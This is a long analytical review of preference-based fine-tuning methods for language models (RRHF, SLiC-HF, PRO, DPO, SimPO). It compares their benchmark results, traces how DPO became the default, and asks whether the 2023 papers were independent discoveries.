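| SFT | 0.532 | | | |
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29 | 37 | 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 33 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 29 | 13 |

RRHF and PRO did not improve on SFT. This contradicts Song and colleagues, who found PRO 2.6 points ahead of DPO on the same dialogues. Both groups used a 6.9-billion-parameter OpenAssistant reward model, so their scores can be roughly compared. On a scale of 0 to 100, RRHF scored about 52 in both studies. PRO scored 55 in Song and colleagues' study and 53 in the other, while DPO scored 53 and 61, and PPO 49 and 72. The different starting models may explain some of this, but more likely Song and colleagues got weaker results from DPO and PPO than those methods can produce.

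Xu and colleagues put a lot of work into improving PPO. With their first version, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 18.0% of the introductory problems in APPS, a set of programming problems, compared with 38.6% after SFT alone. Rescaling the estimates of how much better than expected each token was raised the figure to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%. Most of the PPO baselines in the 2023 papers probably had room for similar gains.

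In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used RRHF and SLiC-HF, but not PRO, as baselines for their own method. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B in two settings. In the base setting, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on public chats and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. In the instruct setting, they started from the chat version released by each model's developer, sampled five responses to each prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst as the preference pair.

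The first number in the table is the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. The second is the win rate against an older GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical questions.

| Method | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.4 / 1.3 | 17.1 / 12.6 | 6.2 / 3.3 | 26.0 / 22.3 |
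| RRHF | 11.6 / 5.8 | 25.3 / 18.1 | 12.1 / 6.3 | 31.3 / 26.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 / 7.3 | 24.1 / 18.9 | 12.3 / 6.0 | 26.9 / 26.2 |
| DPO | 15.1 / 10.4 | 26.8 / 16.3 | 18.2 / 15.9 | 40.3 / 32.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 / 16.6 | 32.1 / 21.0 | 22.0 / 23.4 | 44.7 / 33.8 |

RRHF and SLiC-HF improved on SFT here. In every setting, DPO beat the better of the two on AlpacaEval by 1.5 to 9 points. On Arena-Hard it led in three settings and trailed both in the fourth. This is the best evidence available on the three older methods, because Meng and colleagues tuned every method and had no reason to favour one of these three over another. However, they tested RRHF only on pairs, and it was designed for longer lists.

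SLiC-HF did worse in a larger Google benchmark. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) compared seventeen algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Depending on the task and the judge, SLiC-HF beat the SFT model in 48% to 52% of comparisons, which is no measurable improvement. DPO won 62% to 69%. But this was an online version of DPO that collected new preferences during training, so part of its lead may come from fresher data and not from the loss. Each win rate is also based on only 200 prompts, and Spangher and colleagues put the judge's accuracy at 70%.

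### Smaller differences after tuning

More recent work has mostly compared DPO with its successors. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested eight losses, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o preferred DPO's output to the reference 91.2% of the time, SimPO's 91.6% and the SFT model's 35.6%. On Arena-Hard, with an 8-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 19.0% and SimPO 21.5%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

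The one difference they found to matter was whether a loss compares two responses or raises or lowers each response's score separately. The four losses of the first kind scored 19.0% to 21.5% on Arena-Hard, and the four of the second kind scored 13.5% to 17.3%. They attribute this to every prompt having its own typical score. A pairwise loss doesn't change if both scores shift by the same amount, so training can concentrate on pairs in the wrong order. With a loss on single responses, part of the training goes into moving the typical score. The gap vanished on easy summaries and was unclear for the 3-billion-parameter model on harder tasks, where they think the model lacked the capacity to benefit. RRHF, SLiC-HF and PRO were not in the experiment, but their ranking terms all compare responses with each other, as the higher-scoring losses do.

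*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, March 2026) compared DPO with 19 variants using the same code and data. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model five times with each method and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained with DPO solved 49.76% of the problems, and those trained with a hinge-loss version solved 49.87%. No variant did significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO did significantly worse, at 38.23%.

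That SimPO result is probably an artefact of the settings. SimPO trains the preferred response to lead the other by a minimum amount, measured after multiplying their mean log-probabilities by β. Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5, but Li used 0.1 with a required lead of 0.5. The preferred response's mean log-probability then has to be 5 higher, which makes its typical token about 148 times as probable as one in the other response. Training would have kept widening the gap long after the preferred response was ahead.

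Li found no winner, but the comparison could also have missed real differences of a few points. The top variant beat DPO by 4.1 points, which was not statistically significant under the threshold Li had tightened to allow for 19 comparisons.

Li's rankings also changed with model size. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9% and SFT with 76.4%. Part of the change came from formatting, because the test accepted only answers in a set format and SimPO's model produced it most reliably. A software fault gave every run the same order of training data, so the repeated runs at this size were identical and the two-point gap between SimPO and DPO is effectively based on one run of each.

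The choice of data may matter more than the choice of training method. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while using PPO instead of DPO improved them by 2.5%. The two choices also interact. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a way of selecting preference pairs that worked well with DPO on common tasks but much worse with SimPO and IPO.

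### Why DPO became the default

When Xu and colleagues published their comparison in April 2024, they already described DPO as popular and credited it with many of the best academic results. None of the independent tests above had appeared by then, so they can't explain DPO's early success.

Meng and colleagues attribute DPO's wide adoption to its simplicity and stability, and Liu and colleagues, in their survey, credit its theoretical elegance and computational efficiency. These qualities explain why people chose DPO over PPO, but they explain less about why people chose it over the other three methods, because RRHF and SLiC-HF are at least as simple and don't need a reference model.

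The methods do differ in their theoretical basis. *Insights into Alignment* (2024) describes SLiC and RRHF as effective but lacking "theoretical underpinnings", which DPO supplied. DPO may also have so many variants because researchers can criticize and amend its derivation, but this is a guess, since its popularity could also explain them.

DPO became part of TRL, Hugging Face's free library of training tools, which many open developers already used. With TRL's *DPO Trainer*, a user supplies a model and a set of preference pairs and can start training with a few lines of code. Publishing code was not enough by itself to bring a method into wide use. Song and colleagues released code for PRO, and the RRHF team released a trained chatbot, Wombat, but neither method gained the same place in a library that developers already used.

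In October 2023, Hugging Face released Zephyr, the best-known early demonstration of DPO. Zephyr is a chatbot built by training Mistral 7B with DPO on responses ranked by GPT-4. Kashif Rasul, who contributed DPO to TRL, co-wrote the Zephyr paper. The release date fits Lambert's recollection that DPO took until about autumn 2023 to work well for other groups. Zephyr's training recipe then became a standard starting point, and Meng and colleagues followed it for their base models.

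It is hard to say how much theory, software and a successful public model each contributed to DPO's wider use, because all three arrived within five months and nobody seems to have asked developers why they passed over RRHF or PRO. The timing strongly supports the software explanation, but the library's maintainers may have chosen DPO because they already found its theory or results convincing.

### What survived of the other methods

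RRHF and SLiC-HF now appear mainly as baselines, for example in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025). Several of their components have stayed in use longer as parts of DPO or its successors.

Hugging Face's trainer offers the hinge loss as an option, and PyTorch's *torchtune.rlhf.loss.RSOLoss* implements it with code based on Hugging Face's. Both versions come from the SLiC-HF team's follow-up paper, so they combine the hinge shape of SLiC-HF's loss with DPO's score. *RePO* (2025) builds a newer method on ReLU, the function max(0, z) that gives a hinge loss its shape.

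**The SFT term.** Hugging Face warns users that DPO usually works by suppressing the rejected response rather than by making the preferred one more likely. When Meta trained Llama 3 in 2024, it added an SFT term to DPO, like those in the other three methods, with a weight of 0.2. In the previous section's worked example, DPO's loss did not change when both log-likelihoods fell by another 10 points, but with Meta's term it would rise by 2.

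Adding an SFT loss does not always improve results. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested ORPO, which adds the SFT loss to a logistic comparison of the two responses' odds, on a model that had already been through SFT. The resulting model won 13.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons with the SFT term and 24.1% without it, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. They suggest that the term was redundant, because ORPO's comparison already rewards a higher probability for the preferred response.

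In Li's experiment, by contrast, ORPO with its SFT term was the variant that beat DPO, by 4.1 points. But plain SFT also beat DPO on that task at that size, scoring 54.4% to ORPO's 53.9%, so the term may simply have made ORPO behave more like SFT. On this evidence, a light SFT term is a reasonable safeguard against falling probabilities, but a heavy one can limit what the model learns from comparing responses. In ORPO, as in RRHF, the SFT term had at least as much weight as the comparison.

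**Length normalization.** The Allen Institute for AI used a length-normalized DPO for its open model Tülu 3, in November 2024. This version divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\beta\,\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right).$$

In the worked example, the preferred response had gained 2 over 20 tokens and the other had lost 1 over 10. With per-token averages, the lead is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 instead of 3, so β must be 1.5 instead of 0.1 to give the same loss. Hugging Face now offers a length-normalized loss in its trainer too, and credits the idea to SimPO.

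**A margin without a reference model.** SimPO goes further and drops the reference model. Its score is the mean log-likelihood per token, s, as in RRHF and PRO, and it adds a margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, s(x,y_w) - \beta\, s(x,y_l) - \gamma\big).$$

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is PRO's loss for a pair, without the temperatures or the SFT term. The worked example had means of −1.5 and −1.2, so with β = 2 and γ = 1 the loss is −log σ(−1.6) = 1.78. If the preferred response led by 0.5 per token, the loss would still be 0.69, because that lead multiplied by β only equals the margin γ.

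Meng and colleagues argue that a model should train on roughly the quantity it uses to generate text, which involves no reference model. They examined the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its implicit reward, and in almost half of them the preferred response had the lower mean log-likelihood, as in the worked example. Dropping the reference model also cut training time by about 20% and memory by about 10%, compared with an ordinary implementation of DPO. (Much of the memory saving disappears if the developer runs the reference model separately.)

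The SimPO paper also tested the method with parts removed, using the Mistral base model and AlpacaEval. Removing the margin lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8%. Removing length normalization instead lowered it to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text.

The version without a margin uses the same score as RRHF, but it won 16.8%, compared with 11.6% for RRHF and 15.1% for DPO. RRHF's score therefore doesn't explain its lower win rate in this test. The two differ in RRHF's hinge loss and SFT term, and the ORPO result makes the SFT term a plausible cause. The version without length normalization uses SLiC-HF's score and did about as badly as SLiC-HF, which won 10.9%.

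It is less clear why SimPO avoids the collapse that Song and colleagues saw when they removed PRO's temperatures and SFT term. Meng and colleagues credit a low learning rate and varied data for keeping their models close to the starting point. They also warn that a model could reach a low loss and still degenerate, because nothing in the loss keeps it close to that point.

### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

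The strongest case against DPO as a full replacement for reinforcement learning came from programming. Xu and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama on CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and allowed it ten submissions per problem. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. After DPO on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, the model solved none and wrote many meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO, which trains on the model's own attempts, reached only 3.2%, although test results provided almost perfect labels for those attempts.

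The iterative version of DPO did much better on safety. Starting from a model fine-tuned on Alpaca's data, DPO on a public safety dataset produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, and PPO 99.5%. When Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe responses, DPO's rate rose to 71.8%. A second round of training, using newly sampled responses labelled by a reward model, raised it to 99.7%. PPO's answers were still more helpful, and iterative DPO needed a reward model and repeated sampling, which restored much of the complexity that DPO had removed.

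Reinforcement learning has since come to require less computation. On problems with checkable answers, GRPO needs neither a value model nor a trained reward model. Li ran a version without a KL penalty, which removed the need for a reference model too. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way solved 58.0% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO in a matching set of runs. Training took about six times as long as SFT. Spangher and colleagues found GRPO competitive on human preferences too. It beat the SFT model in 75% of comparisons on Reddit summaries, the best result in their benchmark, and in 68% on dialogue, compared with 69% for DPO.

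These results favour using DPO for qualities that people have to judge and reinforcement learning for tasks that a program can check. Tülu 3 combined them in 2024, using DPO first and then reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers. An engineer similarly wrote in *A practitioner's tour of RL for LLMs* (March 2026) that DPO worked for tone, refusals and persona, but "You cannot DPO your way to math." The quoted claim is too strong as a general rule, since DPO raised Li's 7-billion-parameter model from 75.8% to 83.9% on GSM8K. Li did not run reinforcement learning at that size, so the experiment doesn't show how much higher it would have raised the score.

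Hugging Face still maintained its DPO trainer in August 2026. The trainer supported models that process images and models that call external software, and its default loss remained the logistic one that Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023.

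## How independent the four groups were

Four groups published closely related methods within 80 days, which looks like simultaneous discovery. The first three papers don't cite one another. These three groups worked at different institutions, trained different models, and arrived at losses that can differ on which of two responses a model ranks higher. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the objective of RLHF, while the Alibaba and Google groups adapted a ranking loss from work on summarization.

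One could argue about as easily that the groups shared a single idea. BRIO used the ranking loss in March 2022, and SLiC turned a similar loss into a general training stage that October. RRHF and SLiC-HF changed little except the source of the rankings. Alibaba researchers worked on both RRHF and PRO. All four papers cite the same five works on RLHF and PPO, four from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and describe much the same faults in PPO. On this account, several groups used a known loss in early 2023 because open models and free preference data had given many people a reason to.

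Each account fits some of the groups and not others.

### What the first versions cite

Later revisions can add or drop references, so the first versions are the better guide to what each group had read, or at least to what it chose to acknowledge:

| First version | BRIO | SLiC | RRHF | SLiC-HF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, 11 April | Yes | No | – | – | – |
| SLiC-HF, 17 May | Yes | Yes | No | – | – |
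| DPO, 29 May | No | No | No | No | – |
| PRO, 30 June | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Yuan and colleagues write that BRIO inspired their ranking loss. They were plainly working from its method, because they tried the heavy weights that BRIO recommends for the loss, though weights of 10 and 100 gave worse results than equal weighting. Their April reference list omits SLiC, but the October revision cites it alongside BRIO as an earlier use of such a loss in summarization. The Alibaba group most likely took the loss from BRIO and learned of Google's SLiC afterwards.

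SLiC-HF's origin is even clearer, since five of its six authors had also written SLiC and the paper presents its method as SLiC with a different way of ranking. It describes BRIO as having "a similar intent". PRO, the fourth paper, credits RRHF and DPO in its first version but not the summarization research in BRIO and SLiC.

SLiC-HF has 22 references, and the only one dated 2023 is the conference version of SLiC, which Google had first posted in October 2022. DPO's 45 references are more up to date, but the newest, such as the paper on the Pythia models, come from the first days of April, about a week before RRHF. Both lists are consistent with a literature review that ended before RRHF came out, but also with researchers who had stopped looking for new work while they ran experiments.

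PRO cites work from June but not SLiC-HF, which was six weeks old and closer to PRO's subject than most of the papers it cites. If Song and colleagues could overlook SLiC-HF while surveying this exact area, the Google and Stanford groups could easily have overlooked RRHF.

The missing citations in April and May are only weak evidence that the groups hadn't heard of each other's methods, though, because later versions lack them too. The 2024 version of DPO still cites none of the other three methods, nor BRIO or SLiC. RRHF's October revision adds recent work, including a May paper on self-alignment, but does not cite DPO, although NeurIPS had by then accepted both papers for the same meeting. By that time, the RRHF and DPO groups had almost certainly heard of each other's methods.

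RAFT, which trains only on the best response, appeared two days after RRHF. RRHF calls RAFT contemporary work and the most similar to its own, and RAFT describes RRHF in the same way. None of the four groups wrote anything comparable about another of the four.

### Whether there was time to copy

The main RRHF experiments started from Alpaca, whose recipe Stanford released on 13 March 2023. The RRHF paper came out 29 days later, so the Alibaba group ran those experiments and wrote them up in about four weeks, though it may have had the idea earlier.

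The dates alone don't rule out copying from RRHF. SLiC-HF appeared 36 days after RRHF and DPO 48 days after, which was enough time for a fast team to read RRHF and publish its own version. Google was especially well placed to do so because it already had working code for the SLiC loss.

The dates come close to ruling out influence between SLiC-HF and DPO. DPO was submitted to NeurIPS 2023, whose full-paper deadline was 1 p.m. Pacific time on 17 May. Google submitted SLiC-HF to the preprint server the same day. The server releases new papers at 8 p.m. Eastern time, so the public could not have read SLiC-HF until at least four hours after the deadline. The Stanford group had another 12 days to revise DPO before posting it, but could hardly have added its central derivation after submitting to the conference.

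DPO and SLiC-HF have no authors in common, but private contact between the two groups remains possible. Chelsea Finn and Archit Sharma, two of DPO's authors, had both done research at Google Brain, though they worked on robotics and reinforcement learning and not with the summarization group that produced SLiC-HF.

DPO was posted on 29 May, but the method must have existed by the 17 May deadline, and probably well before, since the group had to train models of up to 6 billion parameters and recruit volunteers for a human evaluation. A delay of a few weeks would be enough to change the order of the first three papers, so the order of publication is a poor guide to who had the idea first.

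### Which choices the losses share

If two of the papers share a design choice that the mathematics doesn't require, that can be evidence that the groups didn't work independently. Scholars trace copying between manuscripts in the same way, by looking for odd errors that two scribes are unlikely to both make by chance.

RRHF and PRO share two such choices. Both score a response with the same formula, its mean log-likelihood per token, and both add an SFT term on the top-ranked response. Song and colleagues explain PRO's loss as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that also draws on contrastive learning, but neither requires dividing by length. They had also run RRHF's official code for their baseline, and the June version of their paper calls RRHF "the state-of-the-art human alignment algorithm". So they probably took PRO's score from RRHF, though the paper never says so.

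RRHF and SLiC-HF both use a hinge loss and an SFT term, but each group could have taken these from BRIO, so the overlap isn't evidence that one copied the other. SLiC-HF kept the margin that RRHF had dropped, and didn't divide by length. One variant of SLiC-HF applies its SFT term to the best of the model's own samples, much as RRHF does, but that is an obvious choice when there is no human-written answer to train on.

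DPO shares none of these features. Its log-ratio to a reference model doesn't appear in the two earlier papers or in PRO, which came later.

### Where DPO came from

Of the four papers, DPO describes its origin in the most detail, in a statement of who contributed what. Sharma began the discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO. Rafailov proposed autoregressive reward models in conversations with Mitchell, and later derived the DPO objective and proved its properties. Mitchell wrote the first code and ran the first experiments.

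Weighted regression is a way to learn from rewards with a loss close to ordinary SFT. A developer samples responses from the reference model, scores them, and trains the policy on all of them, giving more weight to those with higher rewards:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\, \log \pi(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

In the shirt-whitening example used to explain DPO, lemon juice had a reward of 2 and strong acid −1. With β = 1, their weights are 7.39 and 0.37, so one lemon juice sample counts as much as about 20 acid samples. If the policy can be any distribution, the best solution is exactly the formula DPO starts from. Rafailov and colleagues credit that formula to papers from 2007 and 2019, both about weighted regression.

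An autoregressive reward model scores text token by token, as a language model does, so it has the same form as a policy. Weighted regression connects a reward to its best policy. Together, these ideas suggest using one network as both reward model and policy, as DPO does. This account is a reconstruction, because the statement lists the steps without dates and doesn't explain how one led to the next. But every step comes from reinforcement learning or reward modelling, and none requires BRIO or SLiC.

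The separation from research on text generation was incomplete. Sharma also wrote the first analysis connecting DPO with unlikelihood training. But unlikelihood training doesn't compare whole outputs, so the idea of ranking them could not have come from it.

An author statement written after the fact is not neutral evidence, since people prefer to remember their own reasoning. Here the statement is consistent with the mathematics, because a group that started from RRHF's loss would have had no obvious reason to add a reference model, which RRHF was designed to avoid.

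### The Alibaba connection

Both RRHF and PRO list an author named Fei Huang. RRHF gives the affiliation as Alibaba DAMO Academy, the company's research institute, and PRO gives it as Alibaba Group. The name is common, and neither paper prints an email address for Fei Huang, so the title pages don't show whether this is the same person.

The Fei Huang listed on RRHF and the one listed on PRO are very likely the same person. PRO's code is in the DAMO-ConvAI collection, which places that team in DAMO Academy too. Fei Huang was a senior figure in the academy's language research, and the name appears on many of its papers with different teams. In April 2023, the month RRHF came out, the name also appeared alongside Song and most of the PRO team on *API-Bank*, a benchmark for models that use software tools.

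One senior researcher had probably co-authored papers with both teams before PRO existed. This makes an early exchange of ideas plausible, but a name near the end of an author list is weak evidence of who discussed which loss with whom. The connection hardly affects the verdict on PRO, because Song and colleagues cite RRHF and ran its code. It matters more for timing, because colleagues in the same institute could have learned of RRHF before 11 April, which would have given the PRO team more time than the 80 days between the two papers.

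### The six pairs

Shared data and software are poor evidence that the groups were in contact, because anyone could download them and there were few alternatives. They do help explain why the papers came out so close together.

| Pair | Days apart | Later paper cites earlier | People in common | Shared data and code | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF and SLiC-HF | 36 | No | None | None | Probably separate work from a common source, BRIO |
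| RRHF and DPO | 48 | No | None | Dialogues, trlX | Probably independent |
| RRHF and PRO | 80 | Yes | Probably one | Dialogues, LLaMA, trlX, RRHF's code | PRO builds on RRHF |
| SLiC-HF and DPO | 12 | No | None | Reddit comparisons | Almost certainly independent |
| SLiC-HF and PRO | 44 | No | None | None | No direct link; related through RRHF and BRIO |
| DPO and PRO | 32 | Yes | None | Dialogues, trlX | PRO's authors knew of DPO; its influence is unclear |

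Whether RRHF and SLiC-HF were independent depends on how you define the word. Google probably didn't need RRHF, since SLiC-HF follows so directly from Google's own earlier paper. But both groups used the same published loss, so they didn't invent it independently. Their independent contribution was the decision to apply it to human preferences. This was a small step, because two of BRIO's authors had already written in 2021 that human judgments could supply the ranking for such a loss.

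DPO and PRO are the hardest pair to judge. PRO begins by replacing the reward model in the Bradley–Terry loss with the language model, which is also the central step in DPO. Song and colleagues write that DPO "similarly" turns language models into a Bradley–Terry model. They could have taken the step from DPO, or reached it themselves and found DPO while writing their paper.

The experiments support the second possibility. The June version compares PRO with RRHF, PPO and several other baselines, but not with DPO; that comparison appears only in the 2024 version. If the project had started from DPO, it would probably have included the comparison from the beginning. PRO also leaves out the reference model, and the June version doesn't connect its ranking loss to the nearly identical one in DPO's appendix. This suggests that the project was well advanced by 29 May, though DPO could still have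 influenced a late rewrite of the explanation.

### The same months in reinforcement learning

Researchers who trained simulated robots were also trying to remove the reward model. The usual method in their work, too, was to fit a reward model to preferences between trajectories (recorded sequences of situations and actions) and then run reinforcement learning on it. Three papers from the first half of 2023 bear on DPO's independence, and the first version of the DPO paper cites none of them.

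*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) is the closest. It appeared on 24 May, five days before DPO, and also came from Stanford. Its method relies on the Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the total future reward a policy can expect after taking action a in situation s. For a fixed policy, the Q-function determines the reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big],$$

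where s′ is the next situation, V(s′) the total reward expected from there, and γ a discount on future rewards. If an action leads to an expected total of 10, and the next situation is worth 8 after discounting, the action itself must have earned 2. Hejna and Sadigh substitute this expression for the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss and train the Q-function on preferences directly.

DPO makes the same kind of substitution, with a log-ratio of probabilities instead of a difference between values. Hejna and Sadigh still have to extract a policy from the Q-function, whereas DPO's training produces the policy directly. Both papers were NeurIPS submissions, so neither group could have used the other's public version. Informal contact within one university is more plausible than contact with Alibaba or Google. By October, Hejna, Sadigh, Rafailov and Finn had written a paper together, *Contrastive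 Preference Learning*, so the two groups knew each other's work by then, but it is unclear how much earlier they learned of it.

*Beyond Reward* (Kang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) came out a day after Hejna and Sadigh's paper. It represents each trajectory as a vector, searches for a vector that lies closer to the preferred trajectories than to the rejected ones, and trains a policy to act in the way that vector describes. Like DPO, it uses no reward model, but the two methods have little else in common. The paper is useful here mainly because it shows that a method can be months older than its posting date. It appeared at ICML 2023, which had a submission deadline in late January, so the group had the method about four months before posting it.

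*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) covered human preferences only in a version from later in the year. The paper first appeared in January 2023, before all four language-model papers, under the title *Designing an offline reinforcement learning objective from scratch*. That version trained policies to imitate actions that had led to high returns and avoid those that had led to low ones. A reader who looked only at the current title and the original date would credit the group with the idea several months too early.

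These papers make it more plausible that the Stanford group developed DPO without help from RRHF or SLiC-HF, because researchers in Rafailov, Sharma and Finn's field were already aiming to learn policies directly from preferences.

### Were these the same discovery?

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people independently making the same discovery is the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. He thought many discoveries seem to have been made only once because other scientists working on them saw the result in print and abandoned their projects, leaving no trace. If so, more people were working on preference losses in the spring of 2023 than the published papers show. A student with a half-finished version of RRHF when the paper appeared on 11 April would have had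 little reason to publish it.

Counting multiples requires deciding when two discoveries are the same, a difficulty Thomas Kuhn had raised two years earlier. *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959) examines a dozen scientists credited with discovering the conservation of energy between about 1830 and 1850. Kuhn found that they had said rather different things, which looked like one discovery only to people who already knew the finished theory.

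In 2023, RRHF was a way to learn from the best of n responses, SLiC-HF was a form of calibration, and DPO was a solution to the RLHF objective. Papers in 2024 grouped the losses into one family by giving them DPO's score. Whether the methods count as a multiple discovery depends on how they are described. They do if the shared idea is training on preferences through the model's own likelihoods, but if it is fitting a reward written as a log-ratio, DPO was the only one, at least among language-model papers.

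In *Idea Twins* (2020), Michaël Bikard proposed a more mechanical test, which is whether later authors repeatedly cite papers of similar date together, often in the same bracket. He reasoned that scientists who see two papers as the source of one idea will credit both at the same point. Some later authors treat the 2023 papers this way. For example, the 2024 version of PRO cites DPO, RRHF and RAFT in a single bracket, as recent strategies for improving SFT.

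The case also shows how the test can go wrong, since papers that are cited together as similar were not necessarily written independently. Zhao and colleagues cite BRIO and SLiC together as one class of methods, and so does RRHF's October revision. But SLiC tests BRIO's list-wise loss and reports BRIO's scores as the previous best.

### Could anyone have kept the idea secret?

A company might withhold a training method to stay ahead of competitors, or to avoid helping others build models it considers dangerous. Withholding RRHF or SLiC-HF would not have worked for long. If Alibaba had kept RRHF private, Google would still have published a similar method five weeks later, and both methods relied on a loss already published in BRIO.

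DPO is a less clear case because no second group is known to have found it. Its starting formula had been in print since 2007 at the latest, and the Bradley–Terry model since 1952. For years nobody combined them for language models, which suggests that publishing the parts of a method doesn't make its discovery imminent. But few people had a reason to combine them until they had open models and preference data and couldn't run PPO. Hejna and Sadigh made a very similar substitution within days. Someone else would probably have found DPO within a year or so, though this can't be proved from the record.

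Merton's data give a rough sense of the odds. Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three. Suppose that the number of independent finders per idea follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, unconnected events, with an average of μ. The ratio of triplets to doublets should then be μ/3. The data give 51/179 = 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. If one group already has an idea, the chance that at least one other group also finds it is

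$$1 - e^{-\mu} = 1 - e^{-0.85} \approx 57\%.$$

This estimate is crude, because the list contains only the multiple discoveries that historians noticed, and some of the rediscoveries came many years later, when keeping the idea secret would already have served its purpose. The odds of rediscovery were probably much higher in a field as crowded as language-model training in 2023. Still, the calculation is a useful check on the impression that every idea is about to occur to somebody else.

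Even if DPO had stayed secret, the secrecy would have protected little, because other developers could still have used RRHF or SLiC-HF to train on preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO did better than either in most of the tests in the SimPO paper, but that is a much smaller advantage than being the only developer with a way to avoid PPO.

Other groups' early trouble with both PPO and DPO shows that practical knowledge was harder to copy than the formulas. A laboratory that published the equation but not its data, learning rates or failed runs might have kept its lead for nearly as long as one that published nothing.

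A company that kept DPO secret would also have had to find the method's weaknesses with its own staff. After DPO was published, outside researchers identified most of these weaknesses and proposed most of the remedies. They found, for example, that DPO's penalty fails when labels are unanimous.

The example covers only one kind of idea. RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO each fit in a few lines of code, and a university group could test them on public data with eight GPUs. Far fewer groups could rediscover a method that depended on private data or very large training runs, and these four papers don't show how long such a method would stay secret.
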